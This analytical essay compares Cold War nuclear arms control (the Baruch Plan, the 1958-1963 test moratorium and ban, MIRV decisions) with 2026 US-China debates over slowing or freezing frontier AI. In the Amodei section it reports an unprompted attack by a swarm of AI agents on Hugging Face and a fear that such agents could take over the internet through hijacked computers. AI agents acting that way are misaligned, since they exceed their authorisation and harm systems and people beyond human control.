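Gan treats monitoring as something governments can buy. But governments have often refused inspections because of what the inspectors might learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a deal in which one country promises not to build weapons and another checks. The checks have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather use what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces. No deal is possible if any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much to be safe.

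In Coe and Vaynman's model, this conflict is the only thing that can rule out a deal. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, some level of monitoring would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on monitoring being free, and Coe and Vaynman think it nearly is, compared with the cost of weapons. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring alone can prevent an agreement.

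Iraq is the paper's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its programmes, and invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, which differ widely in period, weapons and countries, to test how broadly their theory applies. These arms races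 account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

The conflict between transparency and security could be severe for AI. Large data centres are easy to find, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers, so inspectors have to check how they are being used. In doing so, they may also learn how the leader trains its models. In Gan's simpler formula, if inspections made diffusion 50 percent faster, the catch-up time at the start would fall from 12 months to about 9.7. Monitoring meant to protect the leader would then leave it less time to respond. Since a freeze needs more monitoring as it goes on, inspections could reveal too much before they became too expensive.

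Plan A avoids part of this problem by publishing the research, so inspectors have fewer secrets to discover. But the United States would then give up much of its advantage in methods. Forethought expects that under the plan China would nearly catch up in both algorithms and compute, and would be in a much better position if the agreement collapsed.

Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new chip factories and additional compute, while allowing slow improvements in software. Other countries could see much of the construction from outside, as they once could with warships, and growing compute would no longer shorten the response time. But better software would still make each chip more useful to a cheater, and Forethought warns that it would leak to secret projects more easily than hardware would.

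## Testing the argument on earlier American leads in nuclear weapons

The United States led the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons from 1945 until about 1970, and several times had to decide whether to limit a technology in which it was ahead. If the argument about racing and freezing describes how governments behave, American officials should have sought limits when they expected the lead to shrink and refused them when they expected it to grow. Declassified records and Senate testimony show much of what they expected.

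### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its officials knew that others would eventually build them but disagreed about when. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior scientific advisers, had warned in 1944 that a rival could catch up in three or four.

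That March, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised the State Department on how to prevent an arms race, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They saw no prospect of security in a ban that relied only on inspection, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan based on their report to the United Nations. He proposed an international authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the raw materials (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*).

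Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs in stages as an international authority took over. Until the last stage, it would have kept an arsenal while other countries opened their mines and laboratories. Afterwards, its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs abolished first and the authority set up later. It also refused to give up its United Nations veto, which Baruch wanted to remove in cases of atomic violations. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records the Soviet argument that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries.

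The American offer fits the argument, since a leader that expects to lose a monopoly should try to settle early. The Soviet refusal also makes sense for a follower that expects to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. Better terms might not have changed the result, since Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

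### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The two countries did later freeze nuclear testing for nearly three years. In March 1958 a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe told President Eisenhower that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in almost every weight class of nuclear weapon, and that a test ban would therefore preserve important American advantages (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Four days later the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the West did the same. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the moratorium took effect seven months later, after many hurried tests.

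The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. In a 1969 memo against another moratorium, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Soviets had given no warning and had carried out 113 tests within a year (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*). In a debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Senator William Fulbright said he thought this was different from breaking a treaty because the two sides had only exchanged statements of intent. In December 1959 Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing, and the Soviet Union had warned that French tests might lead it to resume as well.

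In 1961, the United States tested underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but President Kennedy delayed atmospheric tests until the following spring. In Gan's model of an AI freeze, a leader that needs even two months to restart has to end the freeze much sooner. Delay mattered less in 1961 because weapons took so long to develop. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, told senators that a typical new system needed three to eight years (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Approves Test Ban*, 1963).

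### McNamara's case for the 1963 test ban

By 1963 the United States had more than 500 long-range missiles and planned to have over 1,700 by 1966. A London institute estimated that the Soviet Union had at least 75 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union led in very large bombs and had tested one of about 58 megatons. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

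Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". Underground tests were harder and more expensive, and Americans had more experience with them. He thought a ban on all testing, with proper inspection, would do even more to preserve the lead. In The New York Review of Books in 1970, the journalist I. F. Stone cited a Pentagon press officer's memoir to show how McNamara persuaded the military chiefs to support the treaty. One argument they accepted was that unlimited testing was letting the Soviet Union narrow the gap.

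McNamara expected the opposite trend in missiles, where he said American numerical superiority would "increase both absolutely and relatively". So he supported limits on the technology where he expected the lead to shrink, and a build-up of missiles, where he expected it to grow. His position matches the argument more closely than anything else in the three cases.

His critics mostly made different forecasts. In a memo that April, when the administration still hoped to ban all tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) warned that the Soviet Union could secretly conduct tests too small for American instruments to detect. They thought the United States could stay ahead only by testing energetically in every environment. McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, objected that a ban would preserve the Soviet lead in the largest warheads. General Thomas Power,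 who commanded the American bomber and missile force, doubted that the country could or would keep its superiority under the treaty (NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*).

The chiefs eventually accepted the limited treaty in return for promises that included a large programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. By April 1970 the United States had announced 210 more tests. According to Stone, the tests helped designers get more explosive power from smaller warheads, which they needed to fit several on one missile.

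McNamara wanted to win over sceptical senators, so his testimony may exaggerate how much the administration cared about staying ahead. Burr and Montford also stress public fear of radioactive fallout and Kennedy's wish to stop China and other countries from getting the bomb. Fulbright thought Soviet scientists believed that the tests of 1961 and 1962 had brought them roughly level with the United States in many important areas. If he was right, the treaty was easier to reach because each side was fairly content with the position it would preserve.

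McNamara's forecast about missiles held for only a few years. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 because it would have made American superiority permanent. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), Soviet leaders wanted parity before they negotiated. The Soviet Union then built launchers faster than Washington had expected. By 1972 it had enough land-based missiles, built or under construction, to secure a limit of 1,607, compared with 1,054 for the United States.

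### The decision not to ban MIRVs

American officials hoped to make up for this with better technology. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested them in August 1968 and the Soviet Union in the summer of 1973, an American lead of about five years. In June 1972 a White House official calculated that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and Soviet ones 3,700, as long as the Soviet Union had no MIRVs.

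Gerard Smith, who led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted both countries to stop where they were. Soviet missiles could lift about twice as much weight as American ones, so they could eventually carry more warheads. In 1969 his agency calculated that the Soviets could aim 3,200 warheads at American missile silos by putting eight on each of 400 large missiles, and thought this might be possible by 1978.

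According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in June 1969, President Nixon asked who would benefit from a moratorium on MIRVs. Wheeler did not think the United States would. He argued that it needed MIRVs to get through Soviet missile defences and to offset about 300 launchers the Soviet Union was building. Smith asked whether both countries would be better off with MIRVs in ten years, and predicted that both would be worse off.

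A ban had to come early to be verifiable. Satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests, but after testing was complete, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The United States finished its tests in the summer of 1970.

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep MIRVs, but Congress was pressing for a ban. So at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in April 1970, the two men made a proposal they expected Moscow to refuse. It would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspections inside the Soviet Union. Because the Soviet Union could not have tested MIRVs, it could not have developed them. The Soviet counter-proposal banned production and deployment, required no inspections, and allowed testing, so the Soviet Union could have caught up in testing.

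The SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited missile launchers for five years but did not limit MIRVs. The next month, Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for those five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate, it would have closed a gap of 2,200 warheads in less than four and a half years if the American total had stayed the same. Kissinger could be right about the next five years and Smith about the next ten, so a government that asks whether its lead will grow or shrink also has to decide how far ahead to look.

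### Kissinger's regret and the dispute over it

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. He told senators in 1979 that if the United States and the Soviet Union could have avoided developing MIRVs, "we would both be better off". The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon quotes both remarks in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Krepon doubts that Kissinger had thought too little about the problem, because Kissinger sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 explaining how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American missiles.

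Kieninger calls the decision a mistake and thinks Nixon's first months in office were a unique chance to stop the arms race. But he acknowledges that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's proposal, because Nixon forbade Smith to make it. Kissinger later blamed Moscow for ignoring American hints about a ban. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, wrote that the Americans did not want one and hid this by demanding inspections they knew Moscow would reject. The American records that Kieninger cites support Dobrynin's account of the inspections, but they can't show what Moscow would have agreed to without inspections.

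Accounts also differ on why a later attempt to limit missiles with MIRVs failed. Kieninger writes that talks in March 1974 failed because the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, insisted on equal numbers. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalls that Brezhnev offered the United States 1,100 to the Soviet Union's 1,000, and that Washington thought this advantage too small. The Soviet Union later passed 1,000. If Kissinger's memory is right, the United States turned down a small advantage that would have lasted as long as the agreement because it hoped for a larger one.

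### What the three cases can show

The test ban involved two American leads with different expected trends, so the three cases give four comparisons.

| American lead | What officials expected | What the argument recommends | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1946 | It would end, in 3 to 20 years | Seek a freeze | Offered international control but kept its bombs during the transition |
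| Warhead technology, 1963 | It would shrink if both sides tested freely | Seek a freeze | Agreed to limit testing |
| Number of missiles, 1963 | It would grow | Race | Continued its build-up |
| MIRVs, 1969 to 1972 | It would last five years but perhaps not ten | Depends on how far ahead officials look | Raced |

American choices fit the argument fairly well, but four comparisons from one rivalry are weak evidence. Historians remember these decisions because they were important or went badly, and officials had many other motives. The cases do show that people in government reasoned this way, and that much of their disagreement was about forecasts. They can't show that a freeze would have preserved an American lead, because the United States never got a freeze that covered the whole competition.

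Soviet behavior is discouraging for a leading country that wants a freeze. Moscow refused broad limits in 1946 and 1964, when it was far behind, and began serious talks on strategic weapons only as it approached parity. Inspections were a problem throughout. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare, since inspections that reassured the Americans would also have exposed Soviet weakness.

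The limits the two countries did accept moved the competition elsewhere. Testing went underground after 1963, and after 1972 the race shifted from launchers to warheads. Smith had warned in 1969 that an agreement with gaps would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". An AI freeze that capped only the size of training runs would probably push researchers similarly towards more efficient methods.

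### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The test ban took almost five years to negotiate and SALT I took two and a half, while the American lead in AI was probably between four and eight months in the first half of 2026. Talks that long could easily outlast the lead they were meant to preserve. The United States and the Soviet Union had about two years in which they could have verified a MIRV ban, and Nixon's government spent much of that time working out its own position.

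Governments ran the nuclear programmes and could stop tests by order, so Eisenhower could join the moratorium without asking a company to give up its main product. Private companies build frontier AI, so a president who wanted a freeze would have to impose it on firms with investors, customers and large debts, probably through new laws. Kennedy had to accept more underground testing to win the consent of his military chiefs, and AI companies might demand similar concessions.

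Verification is also harder for AI in most respects. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground or releases radioactive material, and other countries can watch a missile test from a distance. An AI data centre is more like a MIRV after testing was complete, because only close inspection can reveal what it is being used for. Proposals to put AI chips in inspected data centres partly follow Baruch's idea of controlling the dangerous materials themselves. The concentration of chip production makes this easier, but an existing model, unlike uranium, is a file that someone can copy.

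The risk of losing control of AI gives both countries a stronger reason to stop than they had with nuclear weapons. A larger arsenal could make war or an accident more likely, but the bombs could not pursue aims of their own. The nuclear cases are therefore a poor guide to how much the leading country should give up for a freeze, though they may be a reasonable guide to how governments bargain.

Fallout was the closest nuclear equivalent, because it harmed people in the countries that tested the weapons as well as people elsewhere. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government estimate that it may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Fear of fallout helped produce the 1963 treaty, but Stone writes that public support for further arms control disappeared once testing in the atmosphere had stopped. A serious AI accident might also persuade governments to agree on limits,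 but they might ban only the kind of system that caused it and keep racing to develop other kinds.

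## Comparing the argument with what Washington and Beijing did in 2026

In September 2026, American politicians and technology executives argued in public about whether to slow AI down. Nearly all of them said the United States had to stay ahead of China, yet reached opposite conclusions. Chinese officials and experts then said both camps wanted the same thing.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

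Dario Amodei of Anthropic started the argument on 12 September with an essay that gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

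He proposes three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

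Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that pacing could provide this time without the United States losing its lead.

In the same essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted the government to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Some arithmetic shows why he needs cooperation and tighter restrictions at the same time.

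Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and the follower's own research keeps it moving at the leader's original speed. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower catches up after 12 months. The leader has then made progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so it has gained six months for safety work. If the leader drops to a quarter of its original speed, the follower catches up after eight months. The leader has then made two months of progress, so it has again gained six months. However much the leader slows down, it can gain only as many months as it was ahead.

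A lead of four to eight months is therefore too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wants. A lead of 12 to 24 months could provide it, and Anthropic forecast a lead of that size for 2028 if Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls. With a shorter lead, China would also have to slow down, or depend so heavily on copying that it slowed whenever the United States did.

Amodei opposes a freeze. In November he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely. For now he wants a law that would make companies pace their work and set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over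 its own development.

Amodei's views on China rest on a strong belief in the value of being ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Three years is at least four and a half times the lag that evaluators measured in the first half of 2026, so we can infer little from his comparison about a lead of months.

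In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the United States might not be able to control it either.

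Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the government for regulation, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). None of this shows what the companies would give up, because all of them could support a coordinated slowdown in public while expecting it never to happen.

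### Washington's answer

President Trump replied the next day, during a trip to Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that the government could add guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things "that won't happen". On 14 September he called the idea "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world.

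Trump's case depends on two beliefs, that the winner gains a great deal and that the danger is small. Anyone who holds both has a reason to race even when the American lead is wide, and a more urgent reason when it is narrow. Trump did not say whether he expected the lead to grow or shrink.

House Speaker Mike Johnson took the danger more seriously. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its edge over China, and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create and that staying ahead of China was important. Qi cites Reuters for both men's remarks.

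Johnson's objection applies to a halt that China doesn't join, and Amodei had not proposed one. Amodei shares this worry, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted "decisive action" to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson gave details of what Congress should do.

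David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. He told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also pointed out that companies could face huge damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Sacks has good reason to suspect an industry that asks for its own regulation, but his advice doesn't account for competition. In Gan's model, slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than slowing down together.

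The administration had already shown that it would stop a model it considered dangerous. In June it used export control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The White House evidently takes hackers misusing AI seriously, even though Trump made dismissive remarks about machines escaping human control.

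### Beijing's answer

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan notes that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder, calling for open and inclusive development of AI and saying fear-mongering and confrontation would make AI harder to govern. In the remarks Stan and Qi quote, neither ministry says whether China would slow down if the United States did.

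The Chinese experts interviewed by the state newspaper Global Times were more direct. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

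Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a country that is ahead but finding it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. This is almost exactly the argument for freezing before a lead shrinks, but Ma offers it as a reason to distrust the proposal. The Soviet Union rejected the 1964 American freeze proposal for much the same reason.

Ma's reaction points to a problem for any leader that follows the argument. A follower that knows leaders want a freeze when they expect to decline can treat the offer itself as evidence of decline. In the earlier calculation, the follower accepts a freeze if it expects a race to give it no more than 0.475 of future influence. Suppose China expected 0.45, then raised its estimate to 0.50 because the United States suddenly wanted to stop. China would then refuse a freeze that it would have accepted before hearing the offer.

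Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators used the same reasoning before the September summit. They said Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July.

A leader can make this inference less likely by giving reasons to stop that have nothing to do with its own position. Amodei gave one when he described the attack on Hugging Face, since a Chinese company's agents might behave the same way. But he also asked for tighter chip controls at the same time, which made it easy for Chinese experts to ignore that reason. A freelance policy adviser wrote in a letter published by The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called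 it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

These comments are weak evidence of what the Chinese government expects. Global Times chooses its experts, and a government that privately wanted a deal might still let them attack the first American offer. However, the comments show which objections an American negotiator would face.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. Their first meeting, in Beijing in mid-May, brought few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, science and technology specialists discussed newly announced consultation channels, whose value was still uncertain. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive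 and credited the meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

Officials then planned separate talks on AI for September, with Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). A freeze would need such a definition first, because inspectors can't enforce a limit until both governments agree on what it covers.

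When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the three-day summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

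An incident channel could be valuable in a race. If an American company's AI agents attacked Chinese computers without orders, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing retaliated. The channel would lower the risk of war without changing which country was ahead, and that may be why both could accept it easily.

The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous"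 Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention the military agreement. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the security risks of AI and make sure it stays under human control. Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

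BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither Xi's nor Bessent's reported remarks describe one that broad. The agreement it reports may be the same military agreement, since AsiaOne says that one also included other safeguards. BigGo Finance also reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition.

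Xi's call for human control is the closest either leader came to addressing the concern behind a freeze. But he did not propose a limit on how capable models may be, and at the APEC meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government can promise human control over its weapons and still train stronger models as fast as it can. The promise is also hard to check, because nobody outside an army can easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

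Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved throughout. Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips abroad three days before the leaders met. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the restrictions could test the two countries' truce.

### The White House Accord

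The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, two weeks after Trump called the slowdown a hoax. According to Amodei, it called for industry-wide steps similar to the first step of his plan, which is to have outside evaluators work inside each company.

The Accord is neither a freeze nor a slowdown, because a company could let the evaluators in and still train stronger models as fast as before. But Amodei considers such evaluators essential for checking any later promise to slow down.

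Evaluators inside every company could help the American government to bind all its companies at once, which a slowdown would require. They would do much less to reassure China, which has no reason to trust American evaluators' reports on American data centres. Washington would not accept a Chinese evaluator's report on Moonshot or DeepSeek either, so an agreement between the two countries would need evidence that each could check for itself.

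### Offers and threats that might bring China in

Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place. They published their proposal in October, after the first wave of calls for a slowdown. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, describes an exchange in which the United States would threaten to hold back China's progress, then drop the threat in return for a mutual slowdown.

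Amodei's plan involves similar pressure but a different offer. He wants Washington to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China's agreement could depend on whether the controls would then end.

Pressure works best when the follower can end it by agreeing to a freeze. Suppose that with the controls in place China expects 0.45 of future influence from a race, which is worth 0.36 to it after a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If the controls remain under a freeze and reduce China's share to 0.36, the freeze is worth 0.34 (0.36 × 0.95), and China refuses. If the United States lifts the controls in return for a freeze and China's share is 0.40, the freeze is worth 0.38, and China accepts.

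Lifting the controls would leave China stronger if the freeze later collapsed, and China would also have to trust the United States to keep its side of the bargain. Nothing Washington did in the autumn suggests that it was offering to lift the controls in exchange for a freeze. In November, Bessent spoke of getting the "proper chip restrictions" in place and did not say that China could do anything to have them removed.

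Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, would also be a weak incentive. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Access to the stronger chips that Chinese companies have been renting abroad would be a much stronger incentive, but it would give away more of the American advantage.

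Goldstein and Salib's threat is also weak because Chinese experts already believe that American policy aims to hold China back. If Beijing expects the pressure to continue whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to sign and a strong reason to speed up its own chipmaking. Washington could make its offer more believable by lifting the restrictions in stages, as inspectors confirm each step China takes.

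Other proposals focus on trust instead of pressure. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Unlike a freeze, the pact wouldn't require either country to stop until a warning sign appeared. But the governments would still have to agree on the signs in advance, and the country gaining ground would have a reason to deny that one had appeared.

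In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers consider how each government could check that the other was keeping its promises. They draw on lessons from earlier cooperation between the two countries, and they think verification could widen the range of risks on which Washington and Beijing can cooperate. Their work addresses the problem that Amodei called his toughest dilemma, but better verification will help only if both governments want an agreement.

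### Which belief divides the speakers

The leader's choice depends on how it expects its lead to change, how dangerous it thinks a race would be, and how likely it thinks the follower is to comply with a freeze. As in the earlier calculation, a freeze that holds gives the leader 0.60 of future influence with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose that if the follower cheats, the leader gets only 0.30 and the risk is as high as in a race. The table shows the lowest chance of compliance at which the leader should still choose a freeze.

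| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Leader expects its share to fall to 0.50 | Leader expects to keep 0.60 | Leader expects its share to rise to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 100% | Never |
| 10% | 60% | 90% | Never |
| 20% | 48% | 73% | 97% |
| 40% | 31% | 46% | 62% |

Trump's statements put him in the top row or above it. He would need to be certain of China's compliance to accept a freeze if he expected the US lead to hold steady, and even certainty would not be enough if he expected it to grow. Better inspections would therefore do little to change his mind, but an accident that convinced him a race was dangerous could do much more.

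Johnson seems to see more danger than Trump, but he talks about a moratorium as something only the United States would observe. For someone who thinks a race carries a 20 percent risk and expects the lead to stay the same, a freeze becomes worthwhile once the chance of Chinese compliance reaches 73 percent. Verification could matter a great deal to a politician with those beliefs.

Amodei sees much more danger than Trump does and has little confidence that China would comply, so he asks for neither a race nor a freeze. He would slow down as far as the lead allows and use chip controls to extend it. This resembles the leader's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is to get ahead and then wait. Amodei and Trump therefore disagree mainly about the risk of losing control. Both want the United States to stay ahead, and the administration has adopted part of what Amodei wants on chips.

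The disagreement between Washington and Beijing is more about trust and whether the US lead is shrinking. The Chinese experts in Global Times think the gap is closing and that American talk of danger hides a wish to preserve the lead. Neither belief requires them to think AI is safe. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but a government can want that and still refuse a deal it thinks would keep it in second place.

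The trend argument fits American decisions in 2026 less well than it fits McNamara's support for the test ban in 1963. The administration refused to slow down and tightened its chip rules, as a country that expected its lead to grow might do. But a government that saw little danger in AI would have done the same whether it expected its lead to grow or shrink. No senior American official publicly argued for a freeze on the grounds that the lead was about to disappear.

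If American officials decided the lead was shrinking, they might not respond as the argument recommends. Many Americans concluded from DeepSeek's success in 2025 that the country had to race harder, and "whoever wins AI wins" supports the same conclusion. A shrinking lead makes a freeze more attractive only to someone who believes China might agree to it and comply.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Another promise about military AI would fit the pattern of the year's earlier meetings. An agreed definition of a frontier model, or talks between technical experts on how to count each other's chips, would be the first sign that the two governments were preparing to limit the race itself.
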